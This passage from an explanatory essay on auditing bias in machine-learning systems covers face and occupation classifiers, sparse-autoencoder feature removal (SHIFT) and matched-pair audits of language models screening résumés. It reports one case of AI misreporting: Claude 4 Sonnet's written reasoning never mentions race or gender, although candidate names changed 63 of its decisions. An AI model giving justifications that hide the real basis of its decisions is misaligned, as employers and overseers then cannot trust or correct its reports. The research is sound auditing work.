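| Truck | 44.8, 45.7, 48.5 | Size | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrian | 38.6, 37.3, 29.7 | Partly hidden | 4.80 | 4.45 |

Size accounts for about half of the differences for cars and trucks, but most of the difference for pedestrians remains unexplained. Controlling for size increased the pedestrian spread from 4.80 to 5.89. Size may have been masking part of the gap, or the smaller samples may have made the scores less reliable. Sudhakar and colleagues did not have enough images to control for several factors at once, and they warn that their method finds correlations and does not prove causes.

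Even a full explanation of the disparity would not always make it acceptable. The dataset had more nighttime images from low-income areas, possibly because of how people collected them, and a more balanced collection would correct that. But if cars in poorer neighborhoods actually tend to look smaller from a passing camera, the detector will miss more of them in use too. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest using a detector that handles small objects better.

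### Changing one attribute at a time

Statistical controls can account only for recorded differences. A researcher can instead run a matched-pair test by generating artificial faces, changing one attribute and trying to keep the rest of the image the same.

Suppose that software that classifies faces by gender misclassifies 20% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their skin color. If 60% of the dark-skinned women in a photo collection have short hair, but only 20% of the light-skinned women do, the error rate is 14% for dark-skinned women and 8% for light-skinned women. The difference in hair length makes the software appear to have trouble with dark skin. If a researcher darkens the skin in generated faces without changing the hair, the error rate stays the same.

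Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*. They generated series of faces that differed in chosen attributes, and used human observers to guide the changes and judge the results. A conventional analysis of real photographs had indicated that errors in classifying gender depended on the person's gender and skin color. With the generated faces, errors again depended on gender, but also on hair length, age and facial hair rather than skin color.

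An image generator may change more than the researcher intends. When it darkens the skin, for example, it might also change the hairstyle if skin tone and hairstyle were correlated in its training data. This is one reason to have people check the faces. If hair length does explain the errors, the developer can train the audited software on more photos of women with short hair.

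## An occupation classifier that cannot tell gender from profession

Most online biographies use "he" or "she," even though they seldom state the person's gender outright, and a classifier can treat those pronouns as clues to the person's occupation. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues studied this by training classifiers to predict occupations from biographies. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that the dataset has 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The gender labels come from pronouns because the people in the dataset had not reported their own gender (*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, 2024).

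De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap in the classifiers' accuracy between men and women correlated with the gender imbalance in each occupation, which could make the imbalance worse. Suppose that 20% of surgeons are women, and that a recruiter's software recognizes 90% of the male surgeons but only 70% of the female ones. Women then make up only 16% of the surgeons it finds. Deleting first names and pronouns did not completely solve the problem, because other words acted as proxies for gender.

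### No female professors and no male nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these biographies to create a worst case. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

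Statistical control can't separate gender from profession in the training data. Let *P* be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, and let *G* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. An auditor might try to explain the classifier's scores with the regression

score = *a* + *bP* + *cG*.

But *P* equals *G* for every person in the data, so the equation reduces to

score = *a* + (*b* + *c*)*P*.

The regression can estimate the sum *b* + *c*, but not how much of it is due to profession and how much to gender. A classifier that uses only profession fits as well as one that uses only gender, and adding more biographies of male professors and female nurses doesn't help. Matching fails too, because there is no male nurse to compare with a female one, a problem statisticians call a lack of *overlap*. A conditional test would find no bias no matter what the classifier did, as it would for rankings whose task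 features reveal race exactly.

With the balanced set, an auditor could compare male and female nurses. But such data may not exist, for example when each class comes from a different source, as most of the dating photographs of gay and straight people did. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works without labeled examples of the missing groups. An auditor could also run a matched-pair test by changing "she" to "he," but only if the auditor already suspected that gender was the problem.

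### How a sparse autoencoder works

The classifier has two parts. Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, turns each word of a biography into activations. A linear classifier then predicts the profession from the average of these activations over the whole text. Marks and colleagues trained only the linear classifier.

The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret. One responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and even more strongly to anything in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of features that are easier to understand. It works in two steps.

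First, an encoder takes the activations *x*, a list of 512 numbers, and calculates the strength *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) of each feature in a dictionary of 32,768. Most of these strengths are zero. Second, a decoder uses the strengths to reconstruct the original activations:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) *v<sub>i</sub>*.

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed list of 512 numbers, which gives the direction of feature *i*, and *b* is a constant. During training, the network adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

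‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 2 billion words and word fragments of general text, without labels for gender or profession.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, with values (4, 3), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations exactly by using the first direction with strength 4 and the second with strength 3, for a total of 7. It can also use the third direction alone with strength 5. The penalty is lower for the second option, so training tends to produce a separate feature for any combination that occurs often.

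Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders, one for the model's input layer and three for each of its six other layers. In the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, an average of between 54 and 108 features were active at a time. Depending on the autoencoder, the reconstructions missed between 1% and 17% of the variation in the activations. The researchers added the missing part back so that the model's output stayed the same until they removed a feature. But nobody can interpret the missing part, which may also contain information about gender.

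### Estimating the effect of a feature

The next step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. The effect of a feature on one biography is

effect = *m*(*x* with the feature set to zero) − *m*(*x*),

where *m* is the classifier's loss, which is higher when it gives the correct profession a lower probability. A large positive effect means that the classifier needed the feature to get the right answer.

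The 19 dictionaries contain about 620,000 features, too many to switch off one at a time. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's effect from gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes as the feature changes. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient at the feature's current value by the change in the feature. A more accurate estimate, based on Integrated Gradients, uses the average of the gradients at ten points between zero and the current value.

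Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and the loss is the square of its strength. Setting the feature to zero changes the loss by −4. The gradient at 2 is 4, so the simple estimate is 4 × (−2) = −8, twice the true effect. The average of the ten gradients is 1.8, which gives an estimate of −3.6. When the researchers compared their estimates with exact effects on a sample of inputs, both methods were accurate for most of the model, and averaging helped most in the early layers.

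Bilodeau and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients can mislead people about how a model responds to a change. This is less of a concern here because Marks and colleagues used its estimates only to shortlist features. They then intervened on the model's activations by switching off the chosen features, and measured the result.

### A person decides what is relevant

The shortlist for Pythia-70M had 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and looked at which words the model became more or less likely to predict when they switched the feature off. They then judged whether the feature was relevant to telling professors from nurses.

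The researchers removed one feature because it responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née." They kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many of the others detected pronouns or gendered names. In all, the researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and set them to zero. They call this method SHIFT.

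The research team also asked volunteers, mostly machine-learning researchers, to rate how easy features and neurons were to interpret, from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most to the occupation classifier averaged 81.5, and the neurons that mattered most averaged 36.0. The team gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could not tell what the neurons did.

### Accuracy before and after removal

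In the final version of the study, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added a second model, Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They removed 43 of the 46 features on its shortlist. The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman," so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%.

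| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
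| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often.

The first row shows how much the original classifiers relied on gender. Let *t* be the accuracy on profession for male professors and female nurses, the two groups in the training data, and let *u* be the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Accuracy on profession is then (*t* + *u*)/2. Accuracy on gender is (*t* + 1 − *u*)/2, because a correct prediction of profession for a female professor or male nurse counts as an incorrect prediction of gender. For Pythia, this gives 99% for *t* and 24.5% for *u*, so the classifier was wrong about the profession of roughly three quarters of the female professors and male nurses.

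Removing the irrelevant features brought accuracy on gender close to 50% for both models. The researchers then retrained the linear classifiers on the same male professors and female nurses. The bias didn't return, because the features that carried most of the gender information were still switched off. The retrained classifiers did about as well as those trained on balanced data.

Before retraining, Gemma's accuracy on profession was only 76.0%. By the same calculation, it averaged 74.5% on female professors and male nurses, and 77.5% on the other two groups. Its worst group, at 50%, must be one of the first two, because if it were one of the others, the remaining group in that pair would need a score above 100%. So Gemma classified 99% of one of the first two groups correctly and only half of the other. This would happen if removing the features had shifted everyone's score toward one profession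 while the cutoff stayed the same. That is a simpler explanation than a loss of information about professions, and it would also explain why the accuracy recovered after retraining, which resets the cutoff.

Marks and colleagues also used the gender labels in the balanced set to choose what to remove. For Pythia, removing the 55 features chosen this way gave the same accuracy on profession as removing those a person had chosen. For Gemma, removing the features chosen with labels gave higher accuracy, at 80.8%. But removing the 43 neurons most responsible for predicting gender lowered Gemma's accuracy to 65.1%, because those neurons were also useful for predicting profession.

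### Deleting a few words works too

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. Its main evidence is a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biased training data and then trains an ordinary classifier on an early layer of Pythia. This classifier correctly classified 93.7% of the balanced set and 89.2% of the worst group, about the same as SHIFT after retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the simple method reached only 86.5%.

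The post also reports that most of SHIFT's benefit came from features of single words. Of the 55 features that the researchers removed from Pythia, ten came from the input layer, before the model combines words. Removing only those ten raised accuracy on profession to 85.6%, compared with 84% for removing only the other 45. The difference was larger for the worst group, whose accuracy was 72.3% after the first removal and 58.5% after the second.

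Someone who deletes pronouns has to know in advance that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified in advance, which would help an auditor. But their experiment doesn't test this, because the people reading the features had built the biased training set and knew what to look for. A better test would give the features to readers who had not been told what was wrong with the data.

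Deleting words would also be harder if the clues to gender were less obvious. One nurse's biography in the dataset calls her "the mother of two," which would remain after the pronouns were deleted. An auditor could delete "mother" too, but it is hard to list every phrase that reveals gender.

### What the human reader adds

The training data can't show whether the classifier should use gender or profession, since both give the right answer every time. SHIFT solves this by adding a person's judgment, from outside the data, about what is relevant to the job. An auditor makes the same judgment when she chooses control variables or lists the inputs a bank may use.

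The judgment is easy for "née" and "RN," but not for every feature. A feature that responds to text about maternity wards is relevant to nursing, but it may also be a proxy for gender if male nurses seldom work there, so readers might disagree about whether to remove it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between people and between tasks. In their ratings exercise, people often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

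A feature can also mix gender with profession. If the first direction in the earlier example with two activations represents women, the second represents hospitals, and the two often appear together in general text, the penalty favors the third direction, which represents both. Removing it would also remove useful information about nursing, while some information about gender would remain if it were kept.

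The opposite problem is that a concept can be spread over several features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific one already covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. A feature for women might fail to respond to "actress," so removing the feature would leave that clue to gender in place. The dictionary may also lack the feature an auditor is looking for, as happened with race in a study of mortgage decisions.

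Two auditors might not find the same features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

In practice, the auditor may also be unable to check the result. Marks and colleagues could show that the removal worked because they had kept a balanced test set. An auditor whose data included no female professors or male nurses could confirm that the features affected the output, but not that the corrected classifier treated those groups well.

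### Benchmarks without a human reader

Reading features by hand takes time, so researchers comparing many autoencoders automated the selection. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), either a language model judges the features or a probe trained to predict gender picks them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also selects features automatically and reports that removing them makes an occupation classifier depend less on gender. Choosing features with a gender probe requires gender labels, so these tests measure how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts, not whether a person could discover an unknown bias.

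Karvonen and colleagues included a test of this kind in SAEBench, which they used to compare more than 200 autoencoders. It covers four pairs of professions, including surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the misleading signal is whether the review is positive. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before).

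A score of 1 means that removal helped as much as training on balanced data. By this formula, the human-guided removal by Marks and colleagues scores 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma before retraining.

For most designs, the scores for separating gender from profession got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features, so removing a fixed number of them leaves more of the concept behind. But the number of removals did not fully explain the decline. Scores for Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

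Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later tested the benchmark and recommended that researchers stop using this score. He used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), whose true features are known. A perfect dictionary made of those true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 autoencoders he had trained. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On Gemma-2-2B, two of four autoencoders scored worse as training went on, even when the test removed only ten features.

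These findings cast doubt on comparisons that rely on the score. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method scored higher than the standard one at every level of sparsity on a small Pythia model, but only at some levels on Gemma. Chanin's criticism applies less to the original experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly and did not try to rank autoencoders.

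### Larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also tried a faster way to make the shortlist. Instead of estimating effects from gradients, they used lasso regression to predict the profession from the features of a single layer, and ranked the features by their coefficients. A person still decided which ones to remove. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B:

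| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| Lasso shortlist | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| Lasso shortlist, then retrained | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

The method therefore still works on a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, and the number of selected features stayed manageable, at 71 for SHIFT and 59 for lasso. Lasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time a person spent reading. But features for gender and profession are closely correlated in these data, so lasso may drop one of them, and the person would then never see it.

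The concept bottleneck did almost as well without an autoencoder. Marks and colleagues used a version in which the classifier's only inputs are measures of how similar a biography is to each of 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure." A person again has to use judgment, here to choose the words. Testing larger models on the same task does not address the objection that the task is too easy. Those models are also still much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

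Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether removing bias from Gemma-2-9B also removes its ability to recognize demographic groups. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognize which group a name suggested. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by their correlation with the demographic group worked better. An auditor who uses only one method to choose features may therefore miss some that matter.

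## Language models that screen résumés

The training data for the occupation classifier included no male nurses and no female professors. An auditor of hiring software can create missing cases like these by submitting the same résumé under two names, which is called a matched-pair test. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI tools for hiring. Some of these tools are language models, which read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant.

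### One résumé, two names

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known matched-pair test of human recruiters. They sent employers résumés under names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, or among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, recount that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Better qualifications also helped those résumés much more than the others.

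Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the test a formal definition. Let *h* be the model's output and *T*(*x*, *g*) an edit that makes application *x* appear to come from group *g*. The bias against women is then

average of [*h*(*T*(*x*, male)) − *h*(*T*(*x*, female))].

If the model answers only yes or no, this average is the gap in interview rates. Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés under two names, and the model selects 90 for an interview only under the first name and 30 only under the second. The other 880 get the same answer both times, so the gap is 6 percentage points. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the auditor looks only at the 120 résumés whose answer changed. If the name made no difference, they would split about evenly, and a split of 90 to 30 would almost never happen.

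The auditor needs no control variables, because the two résumés are identical except for the trait being tested. She also needs no records of past applicants, and she can run thousands of test applications through a language model without wasting a recruiter's time.

### What else a name reveals

A name conveys more than an applicant's race or sex, because parents' choice of name varies with their education, their income and the decade. Suppose recruiters ignore race but call back 12% of applicants whose names suggest college-educated parents and 8% of the rest. If 80% of the white-sounding names in a test suggest such parents, and only 20% of the Black-sounding names do, the callback rates are 11.2% for white-sounding names and 8.8% for Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names get 27% more callbacks, even though the recruiters respond only to class.

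Age can mislead the auditor in the same way. If the women's names in a test were most popular in the 1950s and the men's names are common at every age, a model that prefers younger applicants will seem to prefer men.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) avoided this problem in one experiment by adding "(she/her)," "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each of 25 gender-neutral names. Since the names stay the same, they can't signal a difference in class or age. Isley and colleagues replaced each applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country to keep the person's apparent nationality the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated the candidate's sex or race in the profile. This removes the ambiguity, but real résumés seldom include such a statement, and a model may react to it differently than to a name.

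How much the confounder matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A recruiter who responds to class still turns away more Black applicants, which may amount to disparate impact. But the test would overstate the harm to Black applicants whose names don't suggest a poorer background, and it would not prove that the recruiter responded to race.

### Adding a company to the prompt

By 2023, researchers had run matched-pair tests on language models and found that a model's racial and gender gaps nearly disappeared when the prompt told it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether this instruction would still work in prompts more like those an employer would write.

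They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly forbade favoring historically disadvantaged groups. Most reported results are averages over the four instructions.

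With simple prompts, the gaps were 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With text from Meta, the open model Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interviews 11 points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed gaps, but these depended on other details of the prompt.

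| Prompt for the commercial models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| Meta's description, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's description, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returns |

Average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of 15. Whenever company details or a demand for selectivity caused a gap, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Text from General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

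The results with simple and realistic prompts may differ partly because the models accepted different shares of candidates. With simple prompts, the open models selected 86% to 95% of candidates for interviews, so few people were close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40% with the realistic prompts. If its scores follow a bell curve and a name always shifts them by the same amount, a 2-point gap at the 87% rate would grow to nearly 4 points at the 40% rate. The actual gap was 11 points, so greater strictness explains only some of the change.

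The acceptance rate also affects whether a regulator would treat the gap as evidence of discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, which American agencies use, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is initial evidence of disparate impact. If the average acceptance rate is 40%, an 11-point gap means the model selects 45.5% of one group and 34.5% of the other for interviews, a ratio of 76%. If the average is 80%, the same gap gives a ratio of 87%, which passes.

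### Reasons that leave out race

An employer who reads the explanations a model writes before it decides may not catch such bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned either one, even where there was a significant gap in interview rates.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning mode, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

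In one example, the model had to choose 20 people from more than 200 applicants. It accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker (He/him)." The résumé described an electrical engineer with about 20 years of military and government experience. The model wrote that Williams's skills from this work were transferable, but it counted the same background against Baker and wrote that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

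Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Only the comparison shows that the model applied a different standard, and since both race and sex changed, it doesn't show which one mattered. Any small edit to the text might have changed some of the 63 decisions, but random changes would go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain a gap of 10 points. The names must have influenced some of these decisions, and the written reasoning gave no sign of it.

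Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on difficult problems that a model can't solve without it. By contrast, a model can judge a résumé first and produce a plausible justification afterwards. They also found hints that sparse autoencoder features related to race and gender were active in the later layers while the written reasoning didn't mention race or gender, but they studied too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

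### A college in place of a name

An employer could delete names and pronouns before the model sees a résumé. To test whether this would be enough, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line, which described the candidate as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network." They used four colleges:

| City | Historically Black college | Predominantly white college |
|---|---|---|
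| Washington, D.C. | Howard University | Georgetown University |
| Atlanta | Morehouse College | Emory University |

With Meta's description in the prompt, the open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, even though the prompt also told them not to discriminate. Deleting names did not eliminate bias here or in the online biographies.

The researchers chose pairs from the same city with broadly similar academic standing, but they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Howard has an engineering school and Georgetown does not, which could matter for a technology job. Morehouse is a men's college, so its name reveals sex as well as race. Prestige is a less likely explanation for this result because Georgetown and Emory usually rank higher, so a model that rewarded prestige would have favored them.

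No choice of colleges can fully solve this problem, because any two real colleges differ in more than the race of their students. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a separate set of texts to find how the models represent race, removed that representation, and checked whether the gap between the colleges shrank.

### Moving race to the midpoint

The other texts were short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which a language model had written for an earlier study. They signaled race and gender through names and other explicit cues. Karvonen and Marks ran these scenarios through each model and recorded the average activations in every layer, *r*<sub>1</sub> for the versions about white people and *r*<sub>2</sub> for those about Black people. They then calculated

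*d* = (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) / (σ + 0.0001),

where σ contains the standard deviation of each activation. Dividing by it gives less weight to activations that vary a lot anyway. Scaling *d* to length 1 gives the race direction *u*.

The position of any activations *v* along this direction is the projection *v* · *u*. The midpoint between the two groups is

*b* = ½ (*r*<sub>1</sub> · *u* + *r*<sub>2</sub> · *u*),

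and the intervention moves every projection to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

The researchers calculated a second direction for gender and subtracted a similar term for it. They applied the change to every word or word fragment of the prompt, in every layer, while the model ran.

Suppose there are only two activations, with equal spread, and the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5. A résumé with activations (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so the intervention changes its activations to (4.3, 2.4). The intervention also moves every other résumé to 4.5 along this direction, without changing its position along the perpendicular direction.

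A simpler method sets the projection to zero. In the example, that would change the activations to (1.6, −1.2), well outside the normal range for either group. The method worked for two of the open models, but it left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers need racial labels only for the scenarios they use to learn the direction, so an employer could apply the change to every applicant without knowing anyone's race. The residualization that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-rays, by contrast, requires every patient's recorded race.

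### Results and costs

In the realistic prompts, the intervention usually reduced the racial and gender gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the company was General Motors and the model had to be highly selective. Before the intervention, the gaps in that setting and in the college experiment were as large as 7.6 points.

To measure unwanted side effects, Karvonen and Marks tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and compared how many candidates the models accepted.

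| Model | MMLU score before → after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

With simple prompts, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If the model had favored Black candidates and women by 12 points each, and the two effects added up, giving everyone the rate for Black women would have raised the average by 12 points. The average rose by 13.5 points, and the study does not describe the intervention as raising everyone to the top group's rate. The intervention must therefore also have made the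 model more lenient in general. An employer would notice, because the model would recommend about a quarter more candidates for interviews.

### Does the direction contain only race?

The intervention also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the scenarios used to compute the direction did not involve Howard or Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race from the colleges. The result shows that the models' responses to colleges and to names had something in common. But names can also signal class, so the direction may reflect class as well as race.

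Suppose a model represents race and class as two directions at right angles, and the names in the scenarios differ by 3 units in race and 1 in class. Removing the combined direction would shrink a gap that came purely from class by 1² / (3² + 1²), or 10%. If the names differed equally in race and class, it would shrink such a gap by half. The large reductions in the study are therefore hard to explain if the college gap came only from class and the direction was mostly race.

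However, the colleges and the names might both signal the same mixture of race and class. Removing the direction would then eliminate the whole gap, and an auditor could not tell how much of it came from race and how much from class. Prestige poses the same problem if the model associates certain names with less prestigious schools.

An auditor could test this with two colleges that have similar racial makeup but differ in prestige or in their students' family income. If removing the "race" direction also shrank the gap between those colleges, the direction would contain more than race. She could also learn the direction only from explicit statements of race, which would leave out the extra information in names.

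Removing a direction may also fail to reduce bias on prompts unlike those used to find it. Karvonen and Marks describe a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who looked for directions that represented race in two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Removing them cut the bias by only about half, and the results generalized poorly to prompts with a different template. Karvonen and Marks got better results when they moved from short scenarios to full résumés, but they used larger models and a different method, so it's unclear what made the difference. An employer would have to repeat the matched-pair test on its own prompts after removing the direction.

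### Audits with opposite results

Other audits differ on which group the models favor. Gerszberg and colleagues gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, 120 résumés from many industries and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and usually rated women as more qualified. Yet most models offered women less money. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries combined, the gap was under 3 cents.

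An employer who tested only the hiring question would have missed the lower pay offers. Neither asking for reasons nor telling the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced the bias, though asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The study's bias score is a poor measure of the size of the gap because it is based on *p*-values. With at least 180,000 queries per model, even a tiny difference can have a *p*-value near zero.

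Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement instead. They asked six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and those with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. The effect size was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every score in one set is higher than every score in the other.

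The effects for race were larger, at 0.65 to 0.76. Non-white candidates got lower scores when an advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style." When the models played job seekers instead of recruiters, those prompted with a non-white identity also expressed less interest in jobs advertised with this wording.

These comparisons have confounders too. In the main gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording (for example, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator"), so the models may have reacted to the type of job. The race experiment kept the titles the same, but its alternative advertisements explicitly welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. This may have raised scores, which would explain part of the difference.

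| Audit | Signal of the group | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns, or colleges | Favors Black candidates and women for interviews |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Names or pronouns | Favors women for hiring, and men for pay in most models |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated sex or race | Against women and non-white candidates with certain wording |

The audits used different models, signals and questions, so we can't tell which of these differences reversed the direction of the bias. The older research that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite also has mixed results. In an audit with more than 360,000 résumés, leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. In another audit, software that retrieves résumés by their similarity to a job description favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An employer can't assume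 that the result for one model or prompt will apply to the model or prompt it uses.

Even a clear gap doesn't show where the bias came from. Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applicants to a master's program, using a numerical summary of each application's text. On a scale from 4 to 20, it rated the male version of an application 0.64 points (±0.56) lower than the female version. A model with more information about the applicants showed almost no gap, which suggests that the officers had not been biased. The first model's gap may therefore come from omitted-variable bias, for example if women had done more public service and the summary didn't record it.

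The researchers then added a known bias to the scores, giving men *b* extra points and taking *b* points from women. According to their formula, the resulting gap in favor of men is

−0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91.

The 0.91 measures how strongly the edits changed the model's ability to tell men from women. With *b* equal to 1, the model would pass on 1.82 of the 2 points of added bias, and the gap would be 1.18 points. A matched-pair test measures only this total. Isley and colleagues note that an Amazon hiring algorithm once penalized the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain." People usually blame biased hiring decisions in its training data, but missing information about the applicants could have produced the same penalty.

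### Mobley v. Workday

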